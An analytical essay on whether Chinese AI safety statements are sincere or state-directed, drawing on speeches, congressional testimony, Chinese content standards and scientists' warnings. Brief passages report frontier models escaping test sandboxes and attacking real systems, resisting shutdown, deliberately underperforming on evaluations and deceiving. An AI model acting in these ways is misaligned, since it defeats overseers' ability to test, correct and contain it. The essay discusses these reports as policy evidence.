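# The skeptical case that Chinese AI safety discourse is state-directed signaling

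## What the skeptics claim and what would count as evidence

Chinese officials, scientists and companies often speak publicly about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and outsiders disagree about how much they can learn from these statements. Xi Jinping, China's president and the leader of its Communist Party, gave one such warning when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, before foreign leaders and delegates. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control", and later called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the next sentence he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which reads as a complaint about American limits on chip sales to China.

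Specialists were unsure what to make of the speech. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called the sentence Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. She took it to mean AI systems misbehaving, but found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real change of posture and suggested that Beijing has more reason to show foreign audiences it shares their concerns as Chinese models approach the frontier, a motive that has little to do with fear.

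Two details count against the idea that Xi was speaking only to foreigners. Nine days before his Shanghai speech, he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official English summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the line about human control but omits the sentence about loss of control. If officials had added the new phrase for foreigners, they would probably have kept it in the summary. The omission is weak evidence, though, because the ministry shortened the whole speech and the full English text came out the same day.

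### Three claims that need separate evidence

Skeptics, most of them American, doubt that such warnings reveal much about what China would do. Their doubts take several forms. Here, "party-state" means the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, and "frontier risk" means severe harm from the most capable AI systems, such as loss of human control or help with biological weapons.

The strongest version of the skeptical case is the scripting claim, which holds that Chinese experts voice AI risks because the party-state tells them to. The filtering claim is that the experts may be sincere, but outsiders hear only the concerns that the party-state permits. The diplomatic-use claim is that the party-state uses talk of AI safety, sincere or not, to gain technology, influence or time.

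Suppose a professor in Beijing warns that AI could help someone design a pathogen. A leaked instruction telling her to say so would support the scripting claim. If censors deleted a colleague's post about police use of AI, that would support the filtering claim without casting doubt on her sincerity. If a Chinese diplomat quoted her in a meeting about chip exports, he would be using her warning for diplomatic purposes, possibly without her knowledge.

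Xi's speech was state-directed by definition, so the open questions about it are whether he is concerned and what he wants from it. The claim that statements are scripted matters for scientists and companies, where it can be hard to tell orders from conviction. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, writing for DigiChina, described officials and academics in Shanghai using careful language that companies will interpret and may benefit from aligning with. A company that repeats Xi's phrase a month later may therefore be neither following orders nor worried about AI. An expert's warning is better evidence of conviction if it came years before Xi gave the same one.

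The diplomatic-use claim has the clearest advocates, and their arguments do not depend on what Chinese scientists believe. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics who say Beijing has long dissembled over arms control and military contacts, and who expect it to use AI talks as "performative cover" for objections to export controls. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, take a milder position. They write that the Chinese side came to the 2024 talks in Geneva wanting those controls lifted, and they advise Washington to reject any trade of chips for safety commitments.

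Some Chinese observers make the same charge against Washington. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, they think the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and turns to pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming. American researchers who fear advanced AI would not accept that this makes their fear insincere, and Chinese researchers can fairly ask to be judged by the same standard.

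The scripting claim is harder to attribute to a named author. Some of its premises appear in congressional testimony, but the witnesses do not draw the conclusion. The filtering claim needs little argument, because the party-state plainly censors its critics. The dispute is over how much this censorship shapes what outsiders hear about frontier risk.

### Aschenbrenner's argument against a treaty

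In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States must beat China to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Skeptics could easily cite him for support, but he nowhere argues that Chinese talk of AI safety is insincere. He writes that he does not know the intentions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), then lists reasons to distrust it, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong. He also describes the CCP as not yet recognizing the importance of advanced AI.

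Aschenbrenner's argument starts from military power. In the Gulf War, a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then give as large an advantage as the coalition had in Iraq. If AI also speeds up AI research, he thinks a lead of months might be decisive, because AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. The leading side might even be able to disable its rival's nuclear weapons, for instance by locating submarines that are now too quiet to find.

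He then dismisses the hope for an international safety treaty as "fanciful". In his view, a government that takes the danger seriously enough to sign will also understand that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. Each side therefore has a strong motive to cheat and reason to fear that the other will cheat first. He uses "breakout" to describe a signatory abandoning the agreement, racing ahead and winning before anyone can respond.

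Aschenbrenner supports the point with a comparison to arms control. The American and Soviet reductions of the 1980s were stable because both countries kept thousands of nuclear weapons. Each could still destroy the other, and a secret crash program would have given a cheater little advantage. When countries disarm almost to zero, or agree on limits while the technology is changing fast, a small hidden effort can overturn the balance. Aschenbrenner cites the arms limits after the First World War and the Washington Naval Treaty as cases in which disarmament reduced stability, and he argues that AI is similar.

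He instead wants the United States and its allies to have a healthy lead, say two years, so that they could use part of it for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical moment. Once the United States is clearly going to win decisively, he thinks it should offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for nonproliferation and safety norms. His model is the nuclear bargain, backed by American military power, in which countries received help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation.

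This argument does not depend on whether either government is sincere. The treaty fails even if both are honestly afraid, and the American government is as free to break out of it as the Chinese government. Proof that Xi meant everything he said in Shanghai would therefore not refute the argument, and the argument is not evidence that he was insincere.

One reply is that the argument applies to fewer agreements than it seems to. The breakout problem arises when an agreement limits capabilities. A hotline for accidents restrains neither side, so neither has much to gain by breaking out of it. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research could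 help both governments keep human control over AI even while they compete. But agreements this light do not stop the race, which Aschenbrenner thinks is what makes the technology so hard to handle safely.

### What witnesses have told Congress

In four long written statements for congressional hearings on China and AI from June 2025 to April 2026, no witness discusses whether Chinese officials or scientists mean what they say about AI risk, although such hearings seem a natural place for the skeptical case. One spoken remark comes close to raising the question.

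Pottinger (2026), in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January to stop sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China. Matt Pottinger chairs the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group. His subject is chips, but he shows one way to weigh Chinese statements. He quotes Xi telling the Party's Politburo to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies, and a leading Alibaba scientist who gave at most a 20% chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years. He believes both statements and supports them with evidence of China's actions, including the nearly $70 billion that Beijing had just set aside for chip subsidies. He also treats the China Semiconductor Industry Association as an authoritative voice because its charter commits it to Party ideology,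 which he takes as a sign of whose view it expresses. A believer in the scripting claim would treat the same tie as a reason to distrust the speaker.

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025) sorts Chinese statements in a similar way. He is head of national security at Anthropic, an American developer that competes with the Chinese laboratories. He accepts Xi's words about the gap as a "rare admission of vulnerability" and dismisses Huawei's upbeat marketing as propaganda. Both statements concern the same technology, and he believes the one that embarrasses the speaker. Chhabra also recalls Stalin's description of writers as instruments of state power, an idea he says Xi has embraced. He uses it to warn about social engineering with AI. He does not apply it to scientists' warnings, though a skeptic could base the scripting claim on it. He comes closest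 to that question when he discusses the conduct of leading Chinese laboratories, which he says do not commonly publish their tests for misaligned behavior, if they run them at all.

*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, April 2026) describes theft, sabotage and the copying of American models through their outputs. Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cites a Chinese law that he says requires any citizen to cooperate with state intelligence work. Such a law gives the party-state a way to pressure scientists, but it is not evidence that anyone has used it to produce warnings about AI. Mahmood calls the intentions of China's leadership "unclear" and suggests that Congress request a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgment by the US intelligence agencies. He also puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, a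 much smaller gap than the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted.

At the June 2025 House hearing, Clark (2025), in *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, reported that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two models from Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, refused 12 and 13. He added that his company saw signs of intervention in DeepSeek's systems mainly in their conformity with Party doctrine. The results suggest that official concern about such weapons was not binding on DeepSeek in mid-2025. They cover only one company and are weak evidence of what ministers or professors believed.

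The remark that comes close is from the same hearing, where the defense analyst Thomas Mahnken worried that too much emphasis on safety could slow the United States down and said that China had no parallel conversation. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi, paraphrases him from the video. Taken at face value, the remark contradicts the scripting claim, since the party-state cannot script a conversation that does not exist. Another witness, Mark Beall, suggested narrow talks with China about certain risks, together with ways to verify what each side does.

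### Cheap talk and costly signals

Pottinger and Chhabra trust statements that embarrass the speaker, and Pottinger also trusts actions that cost money. Game theorists draw a related distinction between cheap talk and costly signals. Cheap talk is a statement that someone can make with little sacrifice whether or not they mean it, so it reveals little. A costly signal is an act that requires enough sacrifice that a party without the professed concern would be unlikely to take it.

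Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer sees a 50% chance that a Chinese speaker's concern is independent, meaning that the speaker holds it for its own sake and not for what they gain by voicing it. The speaker then publicly warns about loss of control. The observer thinks that 90% of speakers with independent concern would give this warning, and 80% of speakers without it. Among 100 speakers of each kind, 170 would give the warning, and 90 of those would be independently concerned. The observer's estimate should therefore rise only from 50% to 53%.

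Now suppose the speaker makes a sacrifice that an independently concerned speaker would make 40% of the time and any other speaker 5% of the time. Among the same 200 speakers, 45 would make it, and 40 of those would be independently concerned, so the estimate rises to 89%. The estimate moves according to the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 1.125 for the warning and 8 for the sacrifice. The same arithmetic works for an observer who starts out more doubtful.

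| What the observer sees (illustrative) | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One warning | 53% | 11% |
| Ten warnings, each made separately | 76% | 27% |
| The costly act | 89% | 47% |
| No costly act, though one was possible | 39% | 7% |

The row for ten warnings applies only if each speaker decides independently. If all ten clear their words with one office, the tenth warning adds almost no evidence beyond the first, so scripting and filtering matter even to an observer who thinks most Chinese scientists are honest. The right-hand column shows how two people can see the same sacrifice and still disagree about the reason for it.

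A government's willingness to make a sacrifice is not necessarily evidence that it cares about safety, because it may have other motives. Arcesati, in DigiChina, mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models, which anyone can now download and run. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the popularity of these models as a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, so restricting access would be a real sacrifice. But Arcesati points out that Beijing might also do it to stop know-how from leaking abroad. Suppose a government concerned about safety would take this step 40% of the time. If an unconcerned government would take it 5% of the time, seeing the step should raise an even-odds estimate that Beijing is concerned to 89%. If an unconcerned government would take it 30% of the time,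 the estimate should rise only to 57%.

Refusals to slow AI development also need careful interpretation. In September 2026, Lee recounts, China's foreign ministry dismissed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". The same month, on a visit to Washington, Xi said that AI must stay under human control. Agreeing to slow down would have been a costly signal. But President Trump also rejected restraint, and a government that is behind might refuse to freeze its rival's lead even if it were very worried about AI. Some Chinese commentators apply a similar test to Washington, arguing in Geopolitechs that if the United States truly fears frontier AI, it should tighten its own rules before asking anything of others.

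Xi's words may be a more credible signal than a diplomat's, because Chinese officials and companies act on them. Schaefer expects the Shanghai speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese developers can publish. Such rules would cost the companies money, but they would be evidence of concern about frontier risk only to the extent that they address it, and China's existing rules for AI services also restrict political content.

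## What Chinese rules mean by AI safety

Chinese officials who promise AI safety use the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. English translators have to pick one, and their choice changes what the promise seems to be about. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard for chatbots and similar services, uses "security requirements" in its own English title. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly wrote "safety" instead, because the text deals more with accidents and unforeseen problems than with deliberate attacks.

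Anquan also covers the security of the regime. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025) has a heading on putting political security first, which here means the Party's hold on power. According to the Carnegie Endowment, senior leaders asked for years that AI be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control more than the behavior of the systems. In September 2021, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology wrote that AI should always be under human control, which may have hinted at concern about the systems themselves. Xi used almost the same phrase in Shanghai in 2026.

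The hazard a speaker names is more informative than their use of the word "safety". An official who describes models that resist being switched off is talking about frontier risk, but one who asks for "safe and controllable" AI may not be.

### The 2023 Measures

The main rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party-run regulator of online content and AI services, issued them with six other agencies, and they took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4(1) requires providers and users to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Party's official list of values. It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and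 obscenity, along with "fake and harmful information". Later clauses cover discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy, which also concern regulators in many other countries.

Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning those that could shape opinion or help people organize. Their providers must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator, in practice before launch. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can order it to suspend its service.

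The CAC's April 2023 draft for comment was stricter than the final text. It covered research and development as well as public services, required an assessment of every public product, and required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text requires only "effective measures" to increase accuracy, and Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The regulators did keep the duty to uphold core socialist values.

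The exemption matters for frontier risk because a very capable model might first deceive its developers or escape their control while still in internal use. Under these Measures, the company would have no obligations to the CAC until it offered the model to the public.

### How a developer tests one question

A standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, turned the political duty into a procedure. It has been in force since November 1, 2025, and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of core socialist values, has eight items that closely follow Article 4(1). The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. No item mentions loss of human control or weapons of mass destruction, though the one on terrorism might cover some requests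 for help with weapons. CSET found that the standard's 2024 predecessor also combined widely recognized risks, such as algorithmic bias, with rules on how to answer questions about China's political system and history.

Suppose a developer is testing how a new chatbot answers "How did Taiwan become a democracy?" She would probably classify the question under undermining national unity, one of the eight political risks. She adds it to a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk, and must update the bank at least once a month. She also needs criteria for distinguishing risky answers from acceptable ones. She then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has staff grade the model's answers by hand, and draws at least 1,000 for grading by keyword filters or other software. The model passes if at least 90% of its answers in each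 draw contain none of the 31 risks.

A refusal would do well on this test because it contains no banned content. But the developer must also keep two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The second must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. In samples of at least 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. If the Taiwan question is in the second bank, the developer needs the model to answer it without undermining national unity, which rewards a model that can recite the official position fluently.

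A model can fail 100 of the 1,000 sampled questions and still pass, so one bad answer about Taiwan would not block a launch. If the bank has 2,000 questions and only the minimum 400 are political, the sample would include about 200 political questions. A model that failed more than half of those would fail the whole test, even if its other answers were perfect.

The standard's catalogue entry (2025) classes it as "recommended", but its introduction lists support for filing and evaluation as one of its purposes. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, described the 2024 predecessor as setting a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17. A company that needs the CAC's acceptance therefore has good reason to follow the recommendation. CSET's translators still doubt that regulators can enforce the more stringent parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release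 new models quickly.

### Colville's reading of the company pledge

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024. They promised a testing system that included red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into unsafe answers. According to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, the pledge showed "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks.

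Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, disagreed in 2025. He argued that the pledge should be interpreted in light of the content standard, because 10 of the 17 signatories had input into the standard. It had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the companies knew what their regulator meant by a safety test when they signed. Colville also pointed to sample test questions, partly written by a body that played a key role in drafting the standard, in which advocacy of human rights can count as a threat to state power and negative foreign opinion of China can count as a national security risk.

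Colville is right that the promise to red-team is ambiguous, since a signatory could keep it by asking its model about Taiwan 50 times. The overlap in names is weaker evidence of what the companies believe. Any company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has to pass the regulator's test, so it has a commercial reason to help write it, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk. A company can also test for both banned political content and help with pathogens. In any case, the companies gave up nothing by signing the pledge. An outsider would need to see the tests they ran afterward to know whose reading is correct.

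Colville also asked three chatbots, from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programs and described the government's work to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's named some, but added government-sponsored initiatives and praise for official policy. When he asked Zhipu's model about Taiwan's democratization, it replied that there was no such thing.

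The standard's paired refusal tests would encourage these answers, but Colville's experiment was very small. Colville asked three models one question and asked one of them a second, with no foreign model for comparison. The experiment also did not test frontier risk. The biological weapons questions Clark described to Congress are a better test of that, and DeepSeek's model did badly on them.

Colville also notes that some safety researchers count an authoritarian government's power to shape public opinion with AI among the catastrophic risks. On that view, a model that passes the Chinese test perfectly is part of the danger, so someone could object to the pledge even if they think it is sincere.

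### Two official lists of risks

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the CAC's magazine in September 2026. The financial site JRJ's *China's Minister of State Security: AI Development Brings Six Major Risks* (2026) lists his six risks in order, with political security first, followed by cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, foreign monopolies on technology, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. On political security, Chen writes that hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumors. He calls this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security", as translated in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

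Chen's six headings do not include loss of control. He comes closest to it under cyberattacks, where he cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a sign that hacking is becoming a fully automated contest of AI against AI, but his concern there is what hostile countries and organizations can do with such models. Puel (2026) introduces a French translation of the essay in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* and remarks that the Party worries most about keeping political control.

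The order of the list is the weaker evidence, because Chen runs the country's main intelligence and counterintelligence agency and official doctrine puts political security first on every subject. Even a minister who was terrified of runaway AI would probably have started with political security. Loss of control appears in none of the six headings, which is stronger evidence because doctrine did not require him to leave it out.

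Twelve days before Chen's essay appeared, a CAC official gave a different list at a domestic press conference on cybersecurity. Jiemian's *Central Cyberspace Administration: AI Faces Five Security Risks* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong put the inherent technical flaws of AI systems first and the sudden growth in their abilities second. Under the second heading, Wang warned of "extreme loss of control", citing recent safety evaluations in which frontier models escaped their sandboxes (sealed test environments) and attacked real outside systems. Harmful content came only fourth. Both officials complained about foreign technology restrictions, but they disagreed about what deserves its own heading, so neither list can represent the view of the whole party-state.

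### The safety framework from version 1.0 to 3.0

TC260, the committee behind the content test, has also written the fullest official Chinese account of frontier risk discussed here. It released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in September 2024, partly to carry out China's proposals for global AI governance, and has issued a new version every September since. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that version 2.0 kept the Party's focus on content but discussed catastrophic risks in more depth. The drafters warned that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive data about such weapons out of training. They also wrote that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.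 Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Chinese readers that the attention to existential risks was one of the most important updates.

Version 3.0 came out on September 14, 2026, the day after news of Chen's essay. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), TC260 wrote in it that AI shows a self-accelerating trend of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better ones. The drafters called for vigilance in case its speed and direction "exceed human anticipation and control". They listed deception and disobedience among the risks of models, and discussed industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately underperformed on evaluations or broke out of containment. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI.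 Its memo collects encouraging statements, so it is good evidence that these passages exist but not of how important they are in the whole document.

A skeptic could answer that TC260 writes such passages for foreigners, since versions 1.0 and 2.0 came with official English translations. Sheehan and Singer considered this for version 2.0 and concluded that the main audience was domestic. TC260 released that version during China's cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly met a week later. Standards bodies had also already used version 1.0 to plan their work. According to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026), version 3.0 was also launched at the cybersecurity week.

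### What the rules show about concern

The content rules are good evidence of what the Chinese state enforces first, but they provide little evidence about whether its concern about frontier risk is real. The Party censored newspapers, films and social media long before it censored chatbots, and it would have written Article 4(1) whether or not it feared losing control of AI. Its attachment to control may even give it an additional reason for that fear, since, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control.

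The lack of comparable rules on frontier risk is more informative. In 2023 it was easy to excuse, because chatbots could already produce banned political text while loss of control was mostly theoretical. That excuse is weaker now that a CAC official has told reporters about models attacking real systems from inside a safety test.

Neither the Measures nor the content standard requires a developer to test for deception, shutdown resistance or the ability to help build a biological weapon. A chatbot that gave the public instructions for such a weapon would probably break the ban on content that endangers national security, so the Measures bind developers on part of the misuse problem. They have no equivalent rule on loss of control. The framework addresses loss of control, but version 2.0 was not binding, and Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary guidance of the US National Institute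 of Standards and Technology. Version 3.0 belongs to the same series. Other Chinese laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, also apply to AI companies, but Chen asked for faster progress on laws specific to AI research, development and oversight.

Officials describe the testing system as unfinished too. In CCTV News' *What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026), a researcher at a state institute outlines a system of company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, of a technical center under the CAC, says in the same report that regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails is still missing and urgently needed.

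Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it, but the ones Sheehan and Singer report as finished by October 2025 dealt with labeling AI-generated content. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. If that standard sets a passing threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the CAC makes filing depend on meeting it, Chinese developers will face a test for frontier risks comparable to the existing one for political content.

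## Who can speak about AI risk in China

Until Chinese regulators adopt such a test, outsiders have to judge China's concern about frontier risk partly by what its experts say, and there are limits on what those experts can say. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticized facial recognition in the city's subway in 2019. More recently she warned that big data surveillance and a proposed national ID system for internet users would greatly expand state control over people's lives. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her.

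In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang argues that the Chinese debate about AI is quiet because the state controls it, and that Americans should not mistake the quiet for consent.

### Wang's argument

Wang cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. She warns against taking Chinese enthusiasm at face value, because people in China form their opinions under censorship. Censors have removed articles in which writers urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

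She also points to the lack of independent pressure groups. American digital rights organizations, unions, environmental activists and parents all press AI companies, sometimes through lawsuits. Since Xi came to power in 2012, the Chinese government has crushed independent organizations and imprisoned human rights lawyers, so people with similar complaints have few ways to act together. Business leaders have also become cautious. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for five years after he criticized financial regulators. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews.

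Wang concedes that the state tolerates some criticism. People do voice worries about scams and lost jobs in public, especially when they frame them as a matter of responsible governance. A Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not fire an employee on the grounds that AI had taken his job, and the case was widely discussed. Beijing also acts quickly against some products it considers harmful, such as chatbots that make users emotionally dependent.

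The survey is the weakest part of Wang's evidence. Someone who fears a catastrophe but expects enormous benefits could still say the benefits outweigh the risks, and Wang does not show how much of the 34-point gap comes from censorship. She herself describes many Chinese users as pragmatists who adopt a tool if it is useful and cheap.

Her evidence of censorship is stronger, but it concerns surveillance, foreign technology and creative work. None of her examples is a warning about loss of control or AI-assisted weapons. The examples suggest that the censors mainly protect the state and its policies. If so, a scientist could warn about runaway AI as long as he did not blame the government.

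### What silence reveals

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese professor is worried about some government use of AI. If speech were free, a worried professor might say so publicly 60% of the time, and an unworried one never would. Hearing nothing should then lower the observer's estimate to 29%. If fear and censorship reduce the 60% to 5%, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to 49%, so the observer learns almost nothing from the professor's silence.

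A warning that stays online shows that the censors permitted it, but not that they asked for it. Censorship can still mislead foreigners about what worries Chinese experts most, even if every statement is sincere. If the experts worry equally about police surveillance and loss of control, but can discuss only loss of control freely, foreigners will think loss of control is their main concern. Lao's criticism is better evidence of conviction than most, because she suffered for it.

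American critics of the AI safety movement can make a similar mistake about silence. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups with a few wealthy backers, Fortune (2025) reported. In January he warned that pessimism could lose the United States the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Someone who agrees with him might add that China has no doomer groups and conclude that Chinese people see little to fear.

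China has organizations that work on these risks. In *AI Policy in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng described her employer, Concordia AI, as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. But Concordia is known for research and convening experts, and Wang is probably right that China has few equivalents of the American groups that openly fight their own government's AI policy. The Chinese government would have prevented such groups from forming whether or not people were afraid of AI, so their absence is weak evidence about public opinion.

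### Who raised the alarm first

The best-known warnings from Chinese scientists about AI began before the country's leaders became interested in the subject, which would be surprising if the party-state had scripted them. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, wrote about a machine "superbrain" that could surpass the human brain. He was hopeful, but added that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils. The blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces his views from that article onward.

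Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, coauthored a paper in 2021 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that Gao and his coauthors feared AGI could repeatedly improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities. Without sufficient countermeasures, they wrote, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of computer science's Turing Award, began mentioning safety in talks around 2020.

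In March 2023, Huang signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that in May 2023, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2023, Xi introduced his Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for keeping AI under human control.

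Sheehan concludes that concern about AI risk began among elite scientists and then gained ground with policymakers. Academics fill China's advisory bodies, and he thinks senior ones often have more say over policy than their American peers. In earlier research for the Carnegie Endowment, he found that academics, bureaucrats and journalists had all shaped China's AI regulations. The call for human control followed this route, appearing in 2021 in the ethical norms of a science ministry committee chaired by the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan. Xi adopted it two years later.

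A skeptic can answer that these scientists were never outside the state. Gao sits on several government advisory bodies and has led a study session for the Politburo. Zeng belongs to the committee that Xue chaired, and Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise. Singer and colleagues point out that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials and keep research in line with national goals. The 2021 norms are therefore both expert opinion and a state document, and the order in which scientists and officials spoke publicly does not rule out that officials encouraged the scientists in private.

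These ties are a good reason to doubt that the scientists would criticize the government, but they do not explain why scientists would raise a danger that its leaders had not yet mentioned. The scientists' statements are also poorly suited to a foreign influence campaign. Most of those collected in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* are in Chinese, and many come from speeches given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. They also show that Mahnken was wrong to suspect, in his 2025 testimony, that China had no parallel conversation about risk.

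The scientists also disagree with one another. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Gao called AGI a distant possibility, while Yao said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Two years earlier, Zhang Bo, another senior Tsinghua scientist, had dismissed the danger of people using AI to create weapons and worried about deepfake fraud instead. Huang coauthored a 2021 paper on AGI, apparently the same one as Gao's, that is muddled in places. The paper proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then says in the next paragraph that recreating those values this way would be extremely difficult. A paper written by a propaganda office would probably have been more consistent.

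For these reasons, the early warnings were probably not scripted, but that does not prove that every speaker was worried. The blog post suggests that some Chinese experts, particularly those who came to the subject recently and say little of substance, want to be seen among the world's farsighted thinkers. Zhang also has a commercial interest, because he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems. Huang risked little by signing the pause letter, since a halt to models larger than GPT-4 would have affected American companies first.

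### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Singer and colleagues name Yao, Xue and Zeng among the people who built the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Xue's institute at Tsinghua cohosted the launch. The association's leaders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its public champion is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, although its website does not mention her.

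CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which Huang chairs. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* attributes this design to political pragmatism, because it spared the government from choosing a winner among rival institutions.

Fu wrote that the association had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department provided it. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, belongs to the industry ministry and does some work for the military industry. It also coordinates the semiconductor association that Pottinger treats as an authoritative voice. The center has little background in AI safety, so it may be in the association to represent industry's interests.

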